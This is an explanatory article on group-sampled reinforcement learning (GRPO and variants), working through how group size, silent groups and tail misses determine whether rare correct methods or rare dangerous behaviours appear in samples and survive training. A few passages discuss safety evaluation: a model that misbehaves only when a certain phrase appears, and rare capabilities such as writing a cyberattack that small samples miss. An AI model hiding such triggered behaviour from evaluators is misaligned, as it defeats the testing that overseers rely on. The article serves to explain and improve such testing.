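# Group-sampled reinforcement learning and the coverage of rare language model behaviours

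## What group-sampled reinforcement learning is and what coverage means

Group-sampled reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. A training program gives the model a prompt, draws several responses and scores each one. It then adjusts the model to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The best-known such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about a model for mathematics. GRPO and its variants have since become a common way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

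Group-sampled reinforcement learning trains a language model on responses sampled from it, usually 8 to 64 per prompt. Many of the model's possible behaviours are much rarer than that, such as an unusual but correct proof, or a piece of dangerous advice that appears once in ten thousand conversations. Whether such a behaviour survives training or is found in testing depends largely on how rare it is and how many responses are sampled.

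### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response ends. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which is usually very small for anything longer than a sentence or two.

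For that reason, behaviours are usually a better unit of analysis than single responses. A behaviour is a set of responses that share some property, such as reaching the right answer by a particular method. Its per-sample probability, p, is the chance that one response to a given prompt is in that set.

In reinforcement learning, the distribution is called the policy and the score of a response is called its reward. An update is a small change to the model's parameters that moves probability from some responses to others. Training doesn't provide correct responses to copy, so the model has to produce one before an update can favour it.

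Rewards can come from a trained grader or from fixed rules. DeepSeekMath used a second network trained to grade solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a reasoning model whose success did much to spread GRPO, used rules for reasoning tasks because DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit a trained grader's flaws when training runs long enough. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass test cases. Researchers call the rule-based version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most work on rare behaviours assumes it, with rewards of 0 or 1.

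### One step of GRPO

A step begins with sampling. For each prompt the current policy writes G responses, the group. DeepSeekMath drew 64 per question and DeepSeek-R1 drew 16, while Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, drew 8. The program scores each response and converts its reward into an advantage, the number that fixes how strongly the update will raise or lower that response's probability:

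advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight responses with one correct, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √7/8, or about 0.33. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.33, about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives general formulas for a group of G responses with k successes. Each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). With four successes out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets only +0.38. In a silent group, where all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

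Every token of a response receives the same advantage. A proof that goes wrong in its last line therefore gets the same −0.38 as one that was nonsense from the start, a problem Ren and colleagues set out to address. Similarly, a successful response gets +2.65 because success is scarce in its group, whether or not its method is unusual. A correct method that no response in the group used gets no direct credit.

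Reinforcement learning algorithms have long subtracted a baseline from the reward, because this makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 algorithm from which GRPO descends, gets its baseline from a value model, or critic, which is a separate network that predicts at each token how much reward the response will eventually earn. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of responses, which requires no extra network and no prediction. DeepSeek's researchers had two objections to the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation that training needs. It is also hard to train, since the reward normally arrives only at the last token and the network must learn to predict it from all the earlier ones. The DeepSeek-R1 paper adds that long reasoning makes this worse,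 because a model that revises its own work may contradict in the second half of a response what it wrote in the first.

The argument for GRPO over PPO was more about saving computing resources than about getting better results. When the DeepSeek-R1 researchers compared them on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close once they had tuned one parameter. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is more contested than its subtraction of the mean. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and Bay and Yearick show that the division, unlike the subtraction, changes what the training maximises.

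After computing the advantages, the program updates the model. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. DeepSeek-R1's training run drew 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. GRPO accounts for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping, a safeguard GRPO keeps from PPO, then limits how much a change in this ratio can increase the objective. The objective stops increasing once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative one.

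Because the limit is proportional, it leaves rare tokens less room to rise. With ε at 0.2, the training objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.5 to at most 0.6 before the next round of sampling, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. *AgentMath* (2025), a later recipe for models that use tools, loosens the upper bound for this reason. DeepSeek-R1's first stage of reinforcement learning set ε to 10, so it hardly clipped at all.

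An optional second safeguard penalises drift from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less similar. DeepSeekMath gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. AgentMath and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drop the penalty so that the model can explore more freely.

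Although the penalty ties the model to its earlier distribution, it protects rare behaviour only weakly. The divergence is an average over responses that the trained policy produces, so a response the policy has stopped producing contributes nothing to it. Suppose training eliminated a behaviour with p = 0.001 and shared its probability among all other responses in proportion. The divergence would be about 0.001, and at DeepSeekMath's weight the penalty would be 0.00004, which is negligible beside advantages of the order of 1.

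### Coverage, pass@k and sharpening

Coverage is the range of distinct behaviours that a model produces within a stated number of samples. Researchers mostly measure something narrower. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the share of problems that at least one sampled response solves, while Huang and colleagues use it for the probability that a model assigns to high-quality responses. That probability determines how fast the share of solved problems grows with more samples.

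The usual yardstick is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses succeeds. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a programming problem on which a single response from Codex, OpenAI's early code model, passed the tests with probability 0.005. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 5% in ten responses, 39% in a hundred and 99% in a thousand. Someone who looked at only a handful of responses would conclude that the model could not solve the problem, when a thousand would almost certainly show that it could.

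In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. Chen and colleagues instead drew n responses (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed the share of all possible selections of k responses that contain at least one correct response. Their results also depended on temperature, which flattens the distribution when high and concentrates it when low. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A coverage figure therefore depends on both the model and how it was sampled.

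A coverage figure also has to be reported with the number of samples used. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so coverage is only informative when the number of samples is practical. Even then, it can be much higher than the success rate from a single attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

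Training can raise the success rate of a single attempt while lowering coverage. This pattern is called sharpening, the concentration of probability on responses that were already likely. Huang and colleagues define it more strictly, as any process that tilts a model toward its own highest-confidence responses without an outside grader. Work on verifiable rewards uses the term more loosely. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes the suspicion that an outside checker mostly pushes the model toward solutions that the base model, the model before this training, could already reach. An earlier result in DeepSeekMath hints at this, since training improved the majority answer over many samples but not pass@k.

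An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a standard method in 30% of responses and by an unusual one in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@k for a correct answer rises at every k, but the chance of seeing the unusual method at least once in a hundred responses falls from 87% to about 10%. Pass@k doesn't capture this loss if it counts only correct answers. On a problem where only the unusual method works, the same shift would lower pass@k.

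### Rare on one prompt, or rare across prompts

So far p has referred to a single prompt. Plyusov and colleagues also define rarity per prompt, calling a set of correct responses rare if it makes up a small part of the total probability of correct responses to that prompt. But a behaviour can also be rare because few prompts bring it out. A model might respond normally to almost everything but misbehave nine times out of ten when a request contains a certain phrase. The behaviour is then rare overall because few requests contain that phrase.

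Two models can have the same overall rate of misbehaviour but differ in how it is distributed across prompts. For example, two models might each misbehave in one response out of 10,000 on average. The first misbehaves with probability 0.0001 on every prompt, while the second always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. An evaluator who draws 100 responses to each of 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of catching the first model at least once and a 1% chance of catching the second. If the evaluator instead draws one response to each of 10,000 different prompts, the chance is 63% for both.

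A larger group helps only with behaviour that is rare among the responses to a single prompt. If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. Each DeepSeek-R1 training step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. With groups of 32, the same number of responses would have covered only 16 questions. If the prompts that trigger a behaviour are missing from the training set, the behaviour won't appear at any group size. Most behaviours that worry evaluators probably occur on only a small share of prompts, and with a small p on those prompts.

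### Training a model and searching it

Evaluators distinguish a model's propensity for a dangerous behaviour from its capability. Propensity is how often the model shows the behaviour as deployed, with ordinary prompts and settings. Capability is whether anyone can get the model to show it at all, and trying to do so through better prompts, more samples or further training is called elicitation. A model that writes a working cyberattack in one response out of 50,000 has a low propensity to do so, but it still has the capability, and a user who can recognise a working attack can obtain one by continuing to sample.

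Group sampling can be used to improve a model or to search it for dangerous behaviour. A developer who uses it to improve a model needs to know how training affects what the model could already do, including correct but uncommon solutions that appeared in no group. If the groups miss a rare behaviour, the trained model may have a narrower range of behaviours. An evaluator might instead reward a dangerous behaviour so that training makes it frequent enough to notice. If no group contains the behaviour, the evaluator gets no signal to train on and may take its absence from the samples as evidence that the model lacks it.

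## The chance that a group contains a rare behaviour, and what is learned from it

A group contains a behaviour when at least one of its G responses shows it. The chance of this is the pass@k formula with k set to the group size:

1 − (1 − p)^G

When G × p is well below 1, the chance that a group of G samples contains a behaviour with probability p per sample is very close to G × p. For a behaviour with p = 1 in 10,000 and a group of 16, this chance is 0.0016, so about one group in 625 contains the behaviour.

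The same formula gives the number of samples, n, needed to see the behaviour at least once with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, the chance that all n responses miss it, (1 − p)^n, must be 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Per-sample probability | Chance at G = 8 | Chance at G = 16 | Chance at G = 64 | Samples for a 95% chance |
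|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 29,956 |

Training uses each prompt only a limited number of times. Ten passes over the data with groups of 16 give each prompt 160 responses, and a behaviour with p = 1 in 10,000 on that prompt has a 1.6% chance of appearing in any of them. If the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt, the chance that it appears somewhere in a batch is much higher. DeepSeek-R1's training drew 8,192 responses at a time, and 56% of such batches would then contain at least one example.

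### Silent groups

GRPO learns from a prompt only if its group contains both a success and a failure. Let p now be the chance that a response earns the reward. All G responses succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the silent-group rate is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

On hard prompts, the first term is negligible. With p = 0.01 and G = 8, the group produces no update 92% of the time, almost always because every response failed. If the prompt also has a more common correct solution, the group can produce an update without containing the rare one, an outcome called a tail miss.

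In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated how many responses it takes on average to get at least one success and one failure. If each response succeeds with probability p, the average is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 3 responses when p = 0.5 and about 100 when p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a group needs about 229 responses to have a 90% chance of containing both outcomes. The researchers also sampled 256 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics prompts and found that a group of 8 is typically enough to contain both outcomes only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

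The overall share of silent groups depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick estimated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. They regard 11% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved them either never or always. This is too strong for the 4% it never solved, since a problem with p = 0.01 has a 53% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and a larger group would sometimes contain one.

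Li and colleagues also tracked silent groups while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 256 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. The share of groups with no success peaked near 95% during roughly the first pass over the data. Late in training, that share had fallen to around 20%, and the share with no failure had risen to 40%. No more than 60% of the responses contributed to an update at any stage.

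The fall from 95% to 20% also shows that p changes during training. The model learned nothing from groups without a success, so much of its improvement on those prompts probably came from what it learned on others. The calculation for a single prompt with a fixed p is therefore too pessimistic when prompts require the same skills. The model still has to succeed on some prompts, which is why Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@8 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to check whether base models were ready for training.

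### What dynamic sampling does with silent groups

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, a widely used way of handling silent groups. The trainer draws 16 responses to each prompt and discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It then samples more prompts until it has a full batch of 512 mixed groups. Without this step, the number of useful groups in a batch falls as the model masters more prompts, so the batch's update becomes smaller and more sensitive to noise.

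Adding dynamic sampling raised the trained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the five changes the DAPO team made to plain GRPO. The team added dynamic sampling last, so this gain doesn't show its effect on its own.

Discarding a group with no successes doesn't make a response to that prompt any more likely to succeed. A prompt with p = 1 in 10,000 still yields a mixed group once in 625 attempts, and in the other 624 an easier prompt takes its place in the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this, arguing that the filter concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty. Li and colleagues object that dropping hard prompts removes an important source of learning, since much of what a model gains comes from turning failures into successes. Dynamic sampling works through the prompts faster, which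 gives each hard prompt more attempts per update, but a success still takes 1/p responses on average.

Generating those extra responses can take a lot of compute. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling drew 3.5 times as many responses as plain GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a training run in which dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that filtering may remove the correct responses and leave only inferior ones.

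Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling uses rare successes poorly. Dynamic sampling removes groups whose G responses are all correct or all incorrect, because every advantage in them is zero. On a hard prompt, a correct response is almost never in such a group, since the other G − 1 responses would all have to be correct too. Filtering therefore barely changes the average advantage of correct responses, multiplying it by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)), where p is the probability that a response is correct. Incorrect responses on hard prompts are often in the removed groups, so filtering multiplies their average penalty by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). At p = 0.1 and G = 8, the factors are 1.00 for correct responses and 1.92 for incorrect ones.

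Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the errors it happened to make instead of building on its few successes. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because filtering doesn't change the advantages within the groups it keeps, and they still sum to zero in each group. Their experiments are better evidence. When they doubled the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half the responses were correct, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5% higher than with the best competing method, for both models they trained.

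Another option is to draw more samples for the prompts that need them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with two questions and 8 responses each. The harder question produces only failures, while the easier one produces both successes and failures within a few responses, so the trainer would do better to draw 4 responses for the easier question and 12 for the harder. If the harder question had p = 0.05, this would raise its chance of at least one success from 34% to 46%. With p = 1 in 10,000, the chance would rise from 0.08% to 0.12%. Li and colleagues' allocation method gave some hard problems 93 responses, but a group of that size would still contain such a rare behaviour less than 1% of the time.

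Sampling more attempts doesn't make the model more likely to succeed on any one of them. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from a misleading partial solution, which the models almost never did at first. Instead of relying on larger groups, they added training on successful repairs that the model had written when the error was pointed out to it.

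A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the first few successes can matter a great deal. Each hard problem contained four decisions on which the policy initially had no preference. After three passes over the data, GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy test problems and none of the hard ones. Phan and colleagues then showed the policy part of a reference solution after it failed, and trained it to give the resulting correct responses without the hint. It then solved 99.5% of the hard problems, although an average of only 7.4 hinted responses per run passed the check for use in training. These were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems. An unusual behaviour in a real model might depend less on recurring decisions.

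### How much one success changes the policy

When m of the G responses in a group succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − m)/m), so a lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1). This is 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64.

These advantages are too small for a very rare success, because the success rate measured in a group of G can't fall between zero and 1/G. If the trainer knew p exactly, the normalised advantage of a success would be √((1 − p)/p), or about 100 for p = 1 in 10,000, but a group of 16 can give at most 3.87. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that, among groups that provide a training signal, correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

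How much the model learns on average depends on how often a success appears and on how large an update it produces. Bay and Yearick show that, with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a prompt is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a direction. The direction raises the probability of the group's successes and lowers that of its failures. With one success, the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, or 0.24 for a group of 16. When p is small, a group contains a success with probability of about G × p, and the average size of the update is

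G × p × √(G − 1)/G = p × √(G − 1)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and G = 16, this average is 0.00039. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, it is 0.48, about 1,250 times as large.

The expected update therefore shrinks in proportion to p. Phan and colleagues prove this for the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect. Their version uses the direction that raises the logarithm of p, so halving p also halves the expected percentage gain in p.

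They also analyse a simplified policy with one adjustable number and two possible responses to a prompt, one correct and one incorrect. The policy does not change until a group contains both responses, which takes at least 1/(G × p) visits to the prompt on average. In the running example, this minimum is 625 visits.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, partly because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than those in between. Without the division, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87, and the average update is p × (G − 1)/G for small p. The division enlarges the signal from a rare success by about √G, or roughly fourfold for a group of 16 and eightfold for a group of 64. The average update is proportional to p with or without the division, so a behaviour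 that is a tenth as likely produces a tenth of the update.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) gives a more favourable theoretical result for unlimited samples, in which GRPO's exact update shrinks only as √p. At p = 1 in 10,000 that gives 0.01, about 26 times the figure for a group of 16. With unlimited samples the standard deviation would be close to √p, so dividing by it would greatly enlarge the signal. In a real group the standard deviation is either zero or at least √(G − 1)/G, so dividing by it enlarges the signal by a factor of at most about √G.

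Even a limited enlargement can help. Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of 8 on 6,000 prompts, using starting success rates from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one could not help with another. The starting rates also came from only 64 attempts per problem, so the simulation provides little evidence about behaviours as rare as 1 in 10,000.

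### Why an update from one success is noisy

The updates vary widely around this average. In the running example, 624 groups out of 625 contribute nothing and one contributes an update of size 0.24. Across groups, the standard deviation of the contribution is about 25 times its mean. Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases both the mean and the spread, so it doesn't make rare successes a more reliable signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends more responses for hard prompts, partly to steady the estimates of the group's mean and standard deviation.

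The direction of the update is also uncertain when a group has only one success, because the update reinforces the whole response, including any false starts and irrelevant remarks. When a group has several successes, the update averages over them, and features unrelated to correctness partly cancel out.

A rare success is also more likely to be a mistake by the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one response in 10,000. On a prompt the model solves half the time, almost all rewarded responses are still correct. On a prompt where real successes are as rare as the checker's errors, half of the rewarded responses are wrong, and a wrong response that is the only one rewarded in its group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87.

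Kaddour measured how GRPO's results worsen as successes become rarer. A small model had to reverse a binary sequence and earned a reward only if the whole output was correct. Random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts for sequences of length 7 and once in 1,024 for length 10. With 8 responses per prompt, GRPO's final error rate was 14.5% at length 7 and 50.4% at length 10. Kaddour's method, which fits the policy to a target distribution over the sampled responses, had an error rate of 7.4% at length 10 with the same number of samples. Part of GRPO's error therefore came from how it used the successes it sampled.

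### Dividing a fixed budget between prompts and samples

Spreading a fixed number of responses over more prompts helps detect a behaviour that few prompts trigger, as in the earlier example of two models. It also affects what GRPO can learn. A developer generating 1,024 responses could draw either 16 for each of 64 prompts or one for each of 1,024 prompts.

Suppose first that a behaviour appears half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. With 64 prompts, the developer has about a 6% chance of including one that triggers it. If one is included, 16 responses to it will almost certainly reveal the behaviour, but two would reveal it 75% of the time. With 1,024 prompts and one response each, every response has a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing the behaviour, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 40%.

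If the behaviour instead has p = 0.001 on every prompt, either plan finds it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64%.

When the developer draws only one response per prompt, the response's reward equals the group mean and its advantage is zero, so a response that shows the behaviour provides no training signal for GRPO. The table adds two intermediate plans and shows how often each produces at least one group that has responses both with and without the behaviour.

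| Plan | Finds the behaviour with p = 0.5 on 1 prompt in 1,000 | Gets a mixed group for it | Finds the behaviour with p = 0.001 on every prompt | Gets a mixed group for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts × 16 | 6% | 6% | 64% | 64% |
| 256 prompts × 4 | 21% | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| 512 prompts × 2 | 32% | 23% | 64% | 64% |
| 1,024 prompts × 1 | 40% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

Using small groups on many prompts has two drawbacks. A lone success gets an advantage of only 1 in a group of two, compared with 3.87 in a group of 16. Small groups also make it harder to tell whether a prompt reliably triggers the behaviour or did so by chance.

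A trainer can still learn from one response per prompt by comparing rewards across prompts. Kaddour notes that GRPO then becomes a version of the older REINFORCE algorithm, with rewards normalised over the whole batch. In a handwritten digit recognition test with one guess per image, this version had a final error rate of 5.9%, compared with 5.3% for a plain policy-gradient method. The batch average does not account for how hard each prompt is, so a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts gets the same advantage as a routine success elsewhere in the batch.

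## How group size decides which rare behaviours are missed

A tail miss occurs when a mixed group contains no example of a rare correct method. Unlike a silent group, it can do damage, because the update raises the probability of the correct responses in the group and may lower the probability of the missing method. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often tail misses occur at each group size.

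### The chance of a tail miss

Take a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability m. Some of the correct responses, say those that use an unusual method, form a rare subset with probability t. The chance that a group of G responses is mixed but contains nothing from the subset is

(1 − t)^G − (m − t)^G − (1 − m)^G

The first term is the chance that no response falls in the subset. The other two terms subtract the groups that would give no learning signal anyway, because their responses were all correct by other methods or all wrong. The table gives values for m = 0.5 and t = 0.01, so one correct response in 50 uses the unusual method.

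| Group size | Group is mixed | Group misses the rare subset | Tail miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98.0% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The chance of a tail miss, shown in the last column, rises at first because half of all pairs are silent and each added response makes a mixed group more likely. It peaks at G = 7. By G = 8 almost every group is mixed, so further responses mainly increase the chance of sampling the rare method, and tail misses become less likely.

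The peak varies by prompt. If the unusual method still accounts for one in 50 correct responses but the model solves the prompt only 5% of the time, the peak moves to G = 78. A group of 8 then has a tail miss only 33% of the time, because two-thirds of groups that size contain no correct response. A training set mixes prompts of every difficulty, and m changes as the model learns, so no single group size is the worst for a whole training run.

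Small groups, including pairs (G = 2), have fewer tail misses only because they produce fewer updates, not because they are good at finding rare methods. Among mixed groups of two, those that miss the subset outnumber those that contain it by 49 to 1. The ratio is 12 to 1 for groups of 8 and 2.6 to 1 for groups of 32.

A group can be large enough for efficient training and still far too small for coverage. Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group must be for its average update to come close to that of an unlimited group. About 10 responses are enough on a prompt that the model solves half the time, and about 70 on one it solves 5% of the time. In the example above, a group of 10 would miss the unusual method 90% of the time.

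For much rarer behaviour, no practical group size is large enough to reach the falling part of the curve. With m = 0.5 and t = 1 in 10,000, even a group of 512 has a tail miss 95% of the time.

### How an unsampled correct response loses probability

The formula counts tail misses but doesn't show what they do to the rare method. For that, Plyusov and colleagues used a simplified model from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, a paper that argues for very large groups. The policy in this model makes a single choice from a fixed list of actions, each of which can stand for a whole response. Every action has a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For a small update, the result is approximately

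change in an action's probability = its probability × (change in its own logit − average change in logits)

where the average weights each action by its probability. An action therefore loses probability whenever its logit rises by less than the average, even if the update never touched it.

Suppose that a policy has three possible responses to a prompt: a common correct one with probability 0.49, a rare correct one with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.50. Suppose also that the rare one never appears in a sampled group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in each group, so training lowers the wrong response's logit by as much as it raises the common one's, and leaves the rare one's unchanged. After the common response's logit has risen by 2 and the wrong one's has fallen by 2, their probabilities are 97.9% and 1.8%, and the rare response's has fallen from 1% to 0.27%. The total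 probability of a correct response has risen from 50% to 98%, but the chance of seeing the rare one at least once in 100 samples has fallen from 63% to 24%.

Normalisation can also raise the rare response's probability. On a harder prompt, suppose the common correct response starts at 4.9%, the rare one at 0.1% and the wrong one at 95%. After a shift of 1 in each direction, the rare response rises to 0.21%, because the wrong response lost more probability than the common one gained. If training continues until the shift reaches 4, however, the rare response falls to 0.04%. An unsampled method is therefore most at risk on prompts the model already solves often, where wrong answers have little probability left to lose. To counter this, Plyusov and colleagues shrink the updates from groups with a high success rate.

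Their analysis includes a second pressure, which they call direct drift. In the *BroRL* model, an update changes an action's logit by

(learning rate / G) × p × (R − S)

Here p is the action's probability, and R is its reward, which is +1 for a sampled correct action, −1 for a sampled wrong one and 0 for any unsampled action. S is the sum of the sampled actions' rewards, each weighted by the action's probability. When the sampled correct actions have more total probability than the sampled wrong ones, S is positive and the logit of every unsampled action falls, correct or not.

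However, direct drift depends on a simplification in the model's objective, which uses the probabilities of sampled actions directly, whereas GRPO divides each by its probability at sampling. With that division and advantages that sum to zero, the first update after sampling leaves the logits of unsampled actions unchanged. For a policy this simple, plain GRPO would then lower the probability of rare correct responses only through normalisation, at least until the next update from the same batch.

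*BroRL* uses the model to conclude, more optimistically, that the total probability of correct actions must rise if the group is large enough. Its theorem splits the change in this total into three parts. Two come from raising the probability of sampled correct actions and lowering that of sampled wrong ones, and neither can reduce the total. The third comes from unsampled actions and can have either sign, but it shrinks as the group grows. An action's expected contribution to this third part scales with p²(1 − p)^G. For an action with p = 0.01, going from 16 responses to 512 reduces the factor (1 − p)^G from 0.85 to 0.006.

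That guarantee applies only to the total probability of correct actions, not to how it is divided among them. Plyusov and colleagues derived how the probability of the unsampled correct actions changes and showed that it can fall while the total grows, as in the first example above.

### A simulation with 128,000 actions

Both teams simulated such a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. In Plyusov and colleagues' version, the correct actions together started with 63% of the probability. One correct action started with a higher probability than the others, which each had about 0.00006. The researchers trained the policy for 1,000 steps at every group size from 2 to 131,072 in powers of two, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

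The researchers recorded the total probability of correct actions and the retained positive mass, which subtracts every loss of probability by an individual correct action. Retained mass equals 1 if no correct action has lost probability and approaches 0 if a few have gained nearly all of it. The total rose at every group size. Retained mass stayed high for policies trained with very small groups, which also learned slowly, and for those trained with very large groups. At intermediate sizes, it collapsed while the total rose quickly.

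Only the largest group size, 131,072, kept retained mass near 1 throughout. A group that large contains each ordinary correct action about eight times on average, so it almost never misses one. According to the formula, the tail-miss chance for such an action is close to 1 over a wide middle range of group sizes and drops only beyond about 32,000 responses. In *BroRL*'s simulation, too, the worst losses among correct actions disappeared when the group was very large. The largest group tested there had 51,200 responses.

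The simulation confirms that the mechanism works as the algebra predicts, but its group sizes don't carry over to language models. Plyusov and colleagues point out that the boundaries depend on the starting distribution. They also used ten times *BroRL*'s learning rate, because at the original rate the policy was still far more varied after 1,000 steps than language models usually are during this kind of training. The same pattern took 50,000 steps to appear at that rate. The simulated actions also share no parameters, so what the policy learns about one action doesn't generalise to the others.

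### The same sweep on a language model

Plyusov and colleagues then used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 39,202 mathematics problems at five group sizes. They tested each trained model on six mathematics benchmarks and three others covering science questions, instruction following and logic puzzles. The last column of the table shows what happened to a fixed set of rare correct solutions.

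| Group size | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tasks pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 0.52 |

Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) improves steadily with group size. Pass@256 on mathematics drops by 11 points between groups of 2 and groups of 8, then recovers about half of that loss at groups of 32. A developer who looked only at pass@1 would see a small improvement from groups of 2 to groups of 8 and miss the drop in pass@256.

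To build the set of rare solutions, the researchers drew 800 responses from the base model to each of 256 training prompts. They kept the correct responses and selected the 1% with the lowest per-token probability under the base model, which left 1,263 solutions. A rise of 0.68 means that the trained model gives a typical token in these solutions about half its former probability. At a group size of 2, the probability drops by about 17%. This measure tracks particular texts, so it could worsen when a model stops using an unusual wording but keeps the method behind it. Still, the measure is worst at the same group size as pass@256 on mathematics.

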